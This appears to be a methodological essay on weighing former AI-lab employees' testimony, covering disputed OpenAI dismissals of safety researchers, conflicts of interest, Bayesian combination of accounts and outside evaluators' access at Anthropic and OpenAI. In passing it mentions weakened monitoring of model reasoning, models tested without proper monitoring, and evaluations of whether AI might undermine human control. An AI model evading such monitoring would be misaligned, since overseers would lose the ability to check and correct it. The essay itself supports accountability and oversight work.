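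The sample is also an imperfect guide to people who speak after leaving, because most of the insiders in it reported while still working for the organisation.

None of these figures measures how often aggrieved people are wrong. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only successful whistleblowers and that their sample is biased towards famous cases. The ten people with grudges show that someone can hold a grudge and be right. But lists of notable whistleblowers leave out people who made false allegations, so the sample would look the same whether there was one such aggrieved employee for each of the ten or a hundred.

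The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records awards to 47 people, or roughly one award for every 530 tips. This ratio does not measure how often whistleblowers are right, though a developer's lawyer could cite it as proof that they are nearly always wrong.

A true tip may still earn nothing, because the SEC pays only for original information that someone provides voluntarily and that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. People must also apply for an award within 90 days of the SEC's notice about a case, and the SEC received only 396 applications in 2024. Since an award comes after the case has ended, many of the 47 recipients probably sent their tips in earlier years.

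The number of tips is misleading too. Two people sent about 14,000 of them, and without those two the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* Excluding their tips more than doubles the award rate, to about one in 230. The following year, two people sent about 12,000 of some 27,000 tips, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

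Even if the accuracy rate for these tips were known, it would not show how often aggrieved employees are right. About 38 per cent of the people who received awards in 2024 were outsiders, such as investors or competitors. The SEC also breaks down tips by type of complaint, such as market manipulation, not by the sender's motive.

The reasons people give for leaving may change over time. Someone who needs a reference may give a polite reason at first and the real one a year later. Someone else may leave on good terms and become bitter after hearing what happened to friends who stayed. There seems to be no published study of this among staff at frontier developers, so a reviewer has to compare each person's accounts, starting with the resignation email and the exit interview. If the reasons have changed, the reviewer should ask what happened in between. For some former OpenAI staff, the answer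 may simply be their release from the exit agreement.

### Disputed dismissals

Motives are especially hard to judge after a dismissal, because each side has a reason to discredit the other. OpenAI has had several such disputes with people who worked on safety.

In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation into leaks, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

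If OpenAI was objecting to that document, both sides agree that he shared it but disagree about whether it was confidential. A reviewer could settle much of this dispute by reading the document and the rules on outside sharing that applied at the time.

Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Aschenbrenner appeared not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return, although 95 per cent of staff did. OpenAI's management may therefore have had a political reason to fire him, but he may also have distrusted management long before then.

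OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, which she called "absolutely false". Her team wrote rules for how people may use the company's products. The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute in February. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* relays the Journal's reporting that she had opposed a plan to allow sexually explicit conversations in ChatGPT. She had also told colleagues that the company's protections against child exploitation content were too weak. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

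Landymore hints that the accusation was connected to a mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister had started, but his only evidence is that the programme existed. Beiermeister's objection to the explicit mode has better support, since Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, reports that an advisory council on well-being and AI at OpenAI had also asked the company to reconsider the release. A reviewer could test her claim about child protection directly, and the result would not depend on how she had treated a colleague.

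OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI announced a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and METR had hired him on contract to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

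| Researcher | The researcher's version | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are standard security practice | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared | The three broke clear rules on sensitive information |
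| Wang | She opened an executive's email by mistake and reported it, having asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access | The access itself was not the problem |

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI's reply about Wang is puzzling because she says the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening the executive's email. If that access was not the problem, OpenAI has not said what it objected to.

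KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said it generally keeps employment matters private. That policy is reasonable, and a detailed public explanation might reveal the secret the company was trying to protect. But Balesni had invited OpenAI to write to the three directly, which would not have required making anything public.

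The researchers know first-hand what OpenAI told them when it fired them, but not why it did so. Korbak wrote that he believed he was fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning, The Indian Express reported. Balesni wrote in early October that the stated reasons were a pretext. After the Journal's report, he wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These appear to be sincere guesses. OpenAI has denied them and is in a better position to know its own motives, but it has an obvious interest in the answer.

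Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November, however, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms were still restrictive. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Under one of the agreements, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Korbak's fear was at most exaggerated, and a poor forecast would be no reason to disbelieve his description of the dismissal meeting.

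### The House Democrats' letter

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

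Those are the right questions, but OpenAI did not have to answer a letter the way it would have to answer a subpoena. The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A developer could reasonably want an exception for someone who publishes a model's design, so the wording of the promise would matter a great deal.

The letter is weak evidence about the dismissals. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", and the details Constantin repeats from the letter had already appeared in the press. The signatories also have motives, since they all belong to one party and want OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight exists.

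But the lawmakers also made a claim that a reviewer could check without deciding who was right about the dismissals. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. Dated messages between the employees and the executives would show whether the employees gave the warnings and how the executives replied.

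### Retaliation or grievance

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has punished a critic or a dismissed employee wants revenge. In both cases, an employee raises concerns, falls out with managers, loses the job and then criticises the company in public. Both can also be true, since an employee whom a company treats unfairly has good reason to be angry.

Neither explanation settles whether the safety criticism is right. Whether OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing the three is a separate question from whether it is making its models harder to monitor.

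Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni co-led a 2025 paper on the importance of monitoring AI models' written reasoning, so they can't have invented that concern to get back at the company. The order of events also gives OpenAI some support, because its investigation followed a news story that seemed to contain secrets, which is an ordinary reason to look for a leak. But this doesn't explain why the investigation ended with these three dismissals.

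Several kinds of record would help more, provided that the reviewer looks at them together.

| Record | Suggests retaliation | Suggests a justified dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Dated messages about the safety concern | Managers turned against the person soon afterwards | Managers took up the concern, or never knew of it |
| Performance reviews | Good until the person spoke up | Similar problems before the person spoke up |
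| Rules, training and permissions | The rule was vague, or a manager had allowed the conduct | The rule was clear, and the person had received a warning |
| Treatment of other staff | Others did the same and kept their jobs | The company also dismissed people who had raised no concerns |
| The decision to dismiss | The reasons changed, or someone wrote them down only after the dispute became public | A document from the time names a specific breach |
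| System logs | No trace of the alleged breach | Clear evidence of it |

In the case of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the most useful comparison is probably with how OpenAI treated other staff. Its security team also called in other employees, according to Hindustan Times. A reviewer could ask how many of them had used Signal with outsiders, how many had turned on disappearing messages, and what happened to each of them. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if several had done both and only the outspoken ones lost their jobs. It would look much stronger if OpenAI had dismissed everyone who did both, including people with no record of raising concerns.

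Some individual claims should be easy to verify. OpenAI should have a record of who gave Balesni permission to talk to Greenblatt, and of Wang's request to have her access to the executive's email removed. The mail system may show how often she opened the executive's messages and how soon she reported the last one.

The disappearing messages are a bigger problem, because evidence that could prove the company right or clear the researchers may no longer exist. Turning on disappearing messages does not show that someone leaked anything, particularly if the practice is as common in Silicon Valley as Korbak says. A reviewer should record that this evidence may be missing without holding it against either side.

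A company may refuse to release a former employee's personnel file, citing the employee's privacy. The reviewer can ask the employee for written consent, since having it largely removes that objection. If the employee won't consent, or the company still refuses, the reviewer should state in the finding which of them refused. If the records don't settle why the employee was dismissed, the reviewer should leave that question open and go on to the safety claims.

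### Interests in both directions

Reviewers also need to ask about a former employee's financial interests and work. A former employee can benefit from praising a developer as well as from attacking it, though people tend to notice the interests of critics more than those of admirers.

| Interest | How it may affect the account |
|---|---|
| Shares kept in the former employer | Discourages criticism that could lower their value |
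| Job or shares at a rival | Encourages criticism of the old employer and silence about the new one |
| Hope of a reference, a contract or investment from the former employer | Encourages praise |
| An investment fund | Depends on what the fund holds, but may encourage confident forecasts |
| A book or paid talks | Encourages drama, and holding back the best material until publication |
| A campaign or a job in AI safety | Encourages emphasis on danger |
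| A lawsuit | Encourages evidence that helps one side |
| A possible whistleblower award | Encourages reports of law-breaking that could bring large penalties |

Jan Leike's move to Anthropic shows why it matters when a source acquired an interest. Anthropic could benefit if researchers thought OpenAI neglected safety, and Leike may already have been considering the job when he wrote his posts about OpenAI. But he may also have chosen Anthropic because he believed what he had written. Either way, OpenAI's usage figures would show whether his team was short of compute. A reviewer should be more cautious about anything he says in Anthropic's favour, since he works there.

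Shares can create a similar conflict. Someone who has left OpenAI for a competitor may own shares in both companies, and it may not be obvious which holding is worth more. If the former employer controls when people can sell their shares, as OpenAI largely did, even a small holding may make them careful about what they say.

Campaigners have an interest in their cause even if it brings them no money. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and co-writers Alex Turner and Amber Scorah attack OpenAI's explanation for the three dismissals. Fortune's summary states that the writers have worked inside a frontier lab and help AI whistleblowers, so readers can take this into account. Turner worked at Google DeepMind, so his time in a lab does not make him a first-hand witness to events at OpenAI.

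The three writers argue that nobody should take OpenAI's word, partly because the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. That record is a good reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it does not show that the company's explanation for the dismissals is false, just as a former employee's grudge does not make an allegation false.

Litigation can affect what people say long before a trial. A dismissed employee who might sue has a reason not to admit any mistake, and a lawyer may advise them to say nothing. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", so more former staff may become witnesses. Witnesses can also help the side that didn't call them. Elon Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, but she made concessions in OpenAI's favour.

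An SEC award can be far larger than a salary, since the law sets it at 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. But a false report is unlikely to earn anything. The main risk for a safety review is that a former employee may emphasise possible securities violations and pass over problems that seem more dangerous but carry no penalty.

### What to ask and what to disclose

The reviewer should put the same questions to every witness:

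1. Why did you leave, and what reason did you give at the time?
2. Did you raise this concern before you left? With whom, and when?
3. Did the company ever warn you, investigate you or receive a complaint about you?
4. Do you own, or expect to receive, shares or payments from this company or any other AI company?
5. Who pays you now, and are you looking for work or investment from anyone in the industry?
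6. Are you writing a book, running a campaign or advising politicians on AI?
7. Are you a party, witness or paid expert in any lawsuit, or have you applied for a whistleblower award?
8. What did the company do well, or, if you admire it, what did it do badly?

The last question is a simple check for selective emphasis. A witness who can describe both good and bad practice in detail may be wrong about either, but is less likely to be leaving one out. Miles Brundage offered both criticism and praise when he left OpenAI.

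Managers and current staff whom the developer puts forward should answer the questions that apply to them. An executive who says the safety tests were thorough may own more of the company than any of its critics, and may receive a bonus when a model launches. The reviewer can check some answers against share records, court filings and public announcements. If a witness hides an important interest, that gives the reviewer a stronger reason for doubt than the interest itself.

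In the finding, the reviewer should disclose relevant interests next to the claim that they might affect. A list at the back is less useful, because readers would have to work out which interest bears on which claim. Exact sums are seldom necessary. An invented example might read:

A former evaluator told us that managers shortened two tests in 2025. The company dismissed her that year for reasons she disputes, and she now works for a competitor. We confirmed from the test logs that both tests ended early, but we could not confirm her view that managers did not care about the results.

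Readers can see from this that her dismissal and new job matter for the last sentence but hardly for the one before it. If a witness is anonymous, the disclosure may have to be limited to "works elsewhere in the AI industry." If even that would identify them, the witness can either allow the disclosure or have the reviewer use the account only as a lead.

Reviewers have their own interests to disclose. METR hired Greenblatt after the dismissals, so it would be a poor choice to decide whether OpenAI was right to object to the researchers' contact with him. It could still assess OpenAI's models if it told readers about the connection.

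The developer should have a chance to respond to each claim before the reviewer publishes. It may say that the witness is bitter or works for a rival, and the reviewer should record this if it is true and relevant. But if the claim was that a test ended early, the reviewer should ask the developer again for the test log.

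## Combining several accounts into a finding

If the developer can't or won't produce the test log, the reviewer may have to base a finding on several people's accounts. A second account can nearly double the reviewer's confidence or leave it almost unchanged, depending mostly on whether the two people learned of the matter separately.

### How much each account adds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here with odds, which compare the chance that a charge is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For each new account, the reviewer multiplies the odds by a factor:

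factor = chance of hearing this account if the charge is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the charge is false

Odds of *a* to *b* convert back to a probability of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

In an invented case, a developer's safety framework requires a panel to assess every new model for cyber risks before release. The reviewer wants to know whether the company skipped this assessment for a model it released in March, and puts the chance that it did at 10 per cent before hearing from anyone.

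A former release manager says she opened the approval page on the morning of the launch and found the panel's entry blank. The reviewer guesses that someone in her job would give such an account 30 per cent of the time if the company had skipped the review, and 5 per cent of the time if it hadn't, because she might have misread the page or invented the story. Her account therefore gets a factor of 6 (30 divided by 5), which raises the probability of a skipped review to 40 per cent.

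A former policy analyst then makes the same charge, but he knows only what the release manager told him over lunch. He would have repeated her story almost as readily if she had been wrong. His account gets a factor of 1.2, mainly because he knew and believed her.

Suppose the reviewer had instead found a former security engineer who has never discussed the launch with the release manager. He says the panel needed his test results for its review and nobody asked him for them. He could be mistaken too, but probably not for the same reason as her, so his account gets a factor of 5.

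| Accounts heard | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Release manager | 1 × 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Release manager and policy analyst | 1 × 6 × 1.2 | 7.2 to 9 | 44% |
| Release manager and security engineer | 1 × 6 × 5 | 30 to 9 | 77% |

An account can also lower the odds. If the panel's former chair says that she held the review by video call, and the reviewer thinks she is four times as likely to say so if it happened as if it didn't, the 77 per cent falls to about 45 per cent.

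All these inputs are guesses, and the starting figure matters a lot. Using the accounts of the release manager and the security engineer, a reviewer who started at 2 per cent would end at 38 per cent, and one who started at 30 per cent would end at 93 per cent. Publishing "77 per cent" as if someone had measured it would therefore be misleading. The calculation is more useful for comparing pieces of evidence and for prompting reviewers to consider how likely they would have been to hear the same thing about an innocent company.

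### Why there is nearly always an accuser

Suppose 200 people have left a developer that did nothing wrong, and each has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistaken accusation against it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. The chance of at least one mistaken accusation is therefore about 87 per cent, and the chance of two or more is about 60 per cent.

The mere existence of an accuser is therefore very weak evidence. Even if a guilty developer were certain to have one, it would multiply the odds of guilt by only 100/87, or about 1.15. That would raise a 10 per cent probability of guilt to just over 11 per cent.

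This doesn't contradict the factor of 6 for the release manager. The 87 per cent covers mistaken charges about anything, including pay, politics and a rude manager. If mistaken charges were spread evenly over 50 subjects, one about the March review would appear only about 4 per cent of the time. The release manager's account is also specific, and she would have seen the page in her job. A reviewer who had already chosen to examine that review can give her account a good deal of weight. One who searched the internet for complaints and picked the most alarming should be more careful, because such a search was almost certain to find some complaint.

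Matching details from independent sources strengthen a finding because mistaken people rarely make the same mistake. If a developer released 20 models in the period and two mistaken accusers each picked one at random, they would name the same model one time in 20. If they also named the same missing approval, coincidence would be hard to believe, though one accuser might have heard the claim from the other.

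The same arithmetic applies to praise. Even a careless developer with 200 former employees can probably find several who will say it took safety seriously. The reviewer should ask how the developer chose them.

### What silence shows

Silence from people who would know is some evidence against a charge, but it doesn't clear the company. Developers sometimes argue that if a charge were true, someone would have said so. Suppose 20 people would know if a review had been skipped, and each would have a 5 per cent chance of speaking up. If they decide separately, there is a 36 per cent chance that all 20 stay silent even though the charge is true. If nobody would make the charge falsely, their silence lowers a 10 per cent suspicion to about 4 per cent.

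The agreements these people signed can change the figure a great deal. The chances of speaking below are invented.

| Situation | Chance that each person speaks | All 20 silent although the charge is true | A 10% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A non-disparagement agreement with vested equity at stake | 1% | 82% | 8% |
| The original assumption | 5% | 36% | 4% |
| A written release from the agreements | 15% | 4% | Under 1% |

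If only 12 of the 20 had signed the restrictive agreement, the figure would be 59 per cent. A reviewer therefore needs to know roughly how many people signed each kind of agreement, and when the company released them from it. Silence from people who left OpenAI in early 2024 meant little at the time, but it meant more after the company lifted its ban on criticism. If people have signed only confidentiality agreements, their silence about details shows little, though the absence of any complaint shows somewhat more.

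The calculation also assumes that people decide separately, which they may not. If there were an even chance that a shared fear would keep all 20 quiet, they would all stay silent 68 per cent of the time. After OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers, he told the Wall Street Journal, in the report that Hindustan Times republished, that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute and was passing on what others had told him, but a reviewer who found OpenAI's staff unusually quiet that autumn should have considered his account.

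Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants staff at AI companies to object "loudly and clearly" when their employer does something wrong. If more of them did, reviewers would hear more accusations, both true and mistaken. They could also treat silence as stronger evidence that staff had seen nothing wrong.

Asking people is usually better than waiting for them to volunteer. If five people who would know have a waiver, and each would independently admit the truth with 50 per cent probability when asked, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that all five would hide it. A public critic's silence about a particular charge can also be informative, because someone who has already attacked a company has less reason to hold back another charge, unless an agreement prevents it.

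### Tracing accounts to a common origin

Before counting witnesses, the reviewer should compare how each learned of the matter and look for overlap. Two people from one team who watched the same event can correct each other's memories, but they may share a misunderstanding, for example if neither knew that another office had carried out the review. Two people at the same meeting can confirm what the speaker said, but both will be wrong if the speaker was wrong. People who rely on the same press story add nothing to it. The reviewer should find the reporter's source, or at least make sure that the source isn't someone already interviewed.

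The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed show why accounts have to be combined claim by claim. Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had worked on the same 2025 paper about monitoring AI models' reasoning, and they wrote jointly to OpenAI's board in October. In November all three criticised the company's new agreements with outside evaluators, and Mowshowitz said their statements mostly made the same points. When judging whether OpenAI gives outsiders enough access, a reviewer should probably treat them as one well-informed group.

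OpenAI called the three employees to different meetings at the same hour to dismiss them, so each is a separate witness to what the company said there. Wiblin notes that they reported different reasons for their dismissals, and he thinks this made the reasons look like pretexts. They may have been, but one investigation could also have found three people breaking different rules.

A published report can also influence what a former employee says. Jacob Coxon told the Journal that METR's findings on the Hugging Face break-in had shocked him shortly before he resigned from Anthropic, so his alarm about the break-in isn't independent of METR's report.

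It helps to ask witnesses whom they have discussed the event with, what they had read about it before writing anything down, and whether they saw a draft of anyone else's statement. Messages and notes written before the first press story are especially valuable. A shared mistake, such as the same wrong date, probably means that one account came from the other or that both came from a document containing the error.

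### Whom to look for

Critics are easy to find because they have already spoken publicly. If each critic recommends two friends, the reviewer can collect many accounts that all come from one social circle.

A dated staff list is a better place to start. The reviewer can mark everyone who would have seen the March review in their job, then approach all of them or a random sample. The list will include people who left happily, moved to another team or are still there. The opening question should be neutral, such as "How did the company approve the March release?", because asking "Why did they skip the review?" reveals what the reviewer suspects.

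People who left on good terms have less reason to make a false charge. If an engineer who still hopes the company does well says that the panel never met, her account should get more weight than the same claim from an angry colleague. A reviewer should also take notice when a harsh critic says that the panel did meet, because a critic has less reason to make a false claim in the company's favor.

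Current employees can say whether the practice continued, and they can look things up, but they risk more by speaking than former employees do. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Privacy would make these interviews more useful, but if managers choose who attends, the reviewer still can't assume that those interviewed are representative.

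The reviewer should record how many people they approached, how many replied and how many knew anything. If four people confirm that a company skipped a safety review, their accounts are stronger evidence if the reviewer asked five people than if the reviewer asked 90 and most of the others said the review had taken place.

### Putting the claim to the developer

A question to the company can identify a source without naming anyone. If only three people opened the approval page on the morning of the launch, asking why the panel's entry was blank that morning would lead the company to suspect those three.

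A safer first step is to request the approval records for every model released between January and June, so the company won't know that the March record prompted the request. The reviewer will also see whether March was unusual. If the March record confirms the gap, the reviewer can show the company that record without mentioning the former employee.

The case is harder when the records don't settle the matter. To be fair, the reviewer must tell the developer what the charge is, in enough detail for it to answer. The reviewer should describe the charge in their own words, include only details that many people knew, and show the source the wording before sending it. If the source thinks even this wording would expose them, the reviewer can use the account only as a lead and should keep the charge out of the report.

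A reviewer can also expose people by contacting them. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the staff's Signal chats with him. A reviewer should therefore avoid company accounts and devices when contacting former staff, and keep names apart from interview notes. Current staff need a channel that the company has approved in writing. Korbak had used Signal and OpenAI's internal Slack to talk to Greenblatt, and he now wants companies to set clear rules for contact with auditors.

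A bare denial from the developer changes the finding little, because most companies would deny the charge whether or not it was true, as Microsoft at first did over the GPT-4 test in India. Records can change it much more. In the invented case, suppose the company produces a signed review from before the launch. The reviewer weighing the accounts thinks such a document would turn up 90 per cent of the time if the review took place, but only 2 per cent of the time if it was skipped. The probability that the company skipped the review then falls from 77 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the company instead searches and finds nothing, and the reviewer expects that result 10 per cent of the time if the review took place and 90 per cent of the time if it was skipped, the probability rises from 77 per cent to 97 per cent.

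The reviewer should give the company a deadline to reply, check that the reply answers the question, and publish its substance alongside the allegation. For example, "We take safety seriously and follow our framework" doesn't answer a question about one review in March. If the company says its framework did not require a review for this model, the dispute is about what the framework required, and the reviewer needs the version in force at the time.

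### Wording the finding

Readers will notice the verb in a finding more than the method behind it. "The company skipped the review" and "a former employee said the company skipped the review" are different findings, and a hurried editor can turn one into the other. It helps to set the wording for each grade of evidence before the interviews start.

| Grade | What it requires | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
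| Confirmed | A reliable record or the developer's admission | "The company released the model without the required review, as its approval log shows." |
| Strongly supported | At least two independent first-hand accounts and no good evidence against them | "Two former employees from different teams gave us separate first-hand accounts that indicate the company skipped the review. The company denies this but gave us no record of a review." |
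| Partly supported | One first-hand account, or several that share an origin | "A former employee who managed releases told us that the panel's entry was blank on launch day. We could not confirm this." |
| Disputed | Credible evidence on both sides | "One former employee said the panel never met, and its former chair said it met by video call. We could not establish who was right." |
| Contradicted | Stronger evidence against the charge than for it | "We heard that the company skipped the review, but it showed us a signed review from three days before the launch." |
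| Not testable | No usable evidence either way | "The company withheld its approval records and nobody with first-hand knowledge would speak to us, so we do not know whether the review took place." |

"We found no evidence that the company skipped the review" can mislead if the investigators didn't look very hard. A better version lets readers judge how much the lack of reports means: "We asked 12 of the 20 people who would probably have known. Nine answered, and none reported a skipped review."

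Each grade should apply to a single claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An overall verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate" would have hidden that difference.

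### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, outside evaluators began working inside two frontier developers, where they could see some of what reviewers previously had to learn from former employees. The terms of this access differ considerably between the two.

In an OpenAI pilot from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The company received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The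 company said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-member METR team. The team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to NDTV, the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of a model). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted contents.

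Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. The company withholds architecture details because it fears leaks, as these evaluators may also work for other developers. It says it generally tries to share those details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

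In a separate study, METR spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could also disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

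Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since faster rivals could increase the danger METR was studying. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR took much of its data from Anthropic.

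Redaction leaves readers in much the same position as an anonymous witness does. They know that METR was well placed to see the evidence, but they can't examine most of it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on judgement that outsiders can't inspect. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. AI evaluators have no standard comparable to those accountants use to check a company's books, so other researchers need the evidence to see whether they would reach the same conclusion.

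OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire set narrower tasks. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in a single large training run, although METR had proposed a broader survey. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack and can talk only to certain people, and that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees told Apollo, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

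Former staff are less necessary as witnesses to current practice when outside evaluators have access to the company. A METR evaluator at Anthropic can ask how a safeguard currently works. Evaluators with access to logs can check an allegation that would otherwise depend on one person's memory.

The evaluations make former staff more useful as sources on whatever the evaluators can't see. At OpenAI, that includes most questions about whether the company follows its framework. At either company, it includes events that happened before the evaluators arrived and left no record. Former staff may also know a lot about the subjects excluded from the evaluations, but confidentiality agreements will probably cover those subjects most strictly.

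Interviews inside a company can also miss problems that few employees know about. If one employee in 20 knew about a skipped test, evaluators who interviewed 15 employees at random would have a 46 per cent chance of missing everyone who knew. A former member of the testing team could tell them whom to ask.

Former staff can also describe how a company decided what to show outsiders. Korbak said he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Balesni wrote that in his last week he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access, despite Altman's promise.

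Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that outside oversight is voluntary and that companies have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. Before agreeing to terms with a developer, an evaluator could therefore ask several people who recently left the company which records would answer the evaluator's question, what the company calls them, and who keeps them. If the developer then excludes those records, the evaluator can say so in the report.
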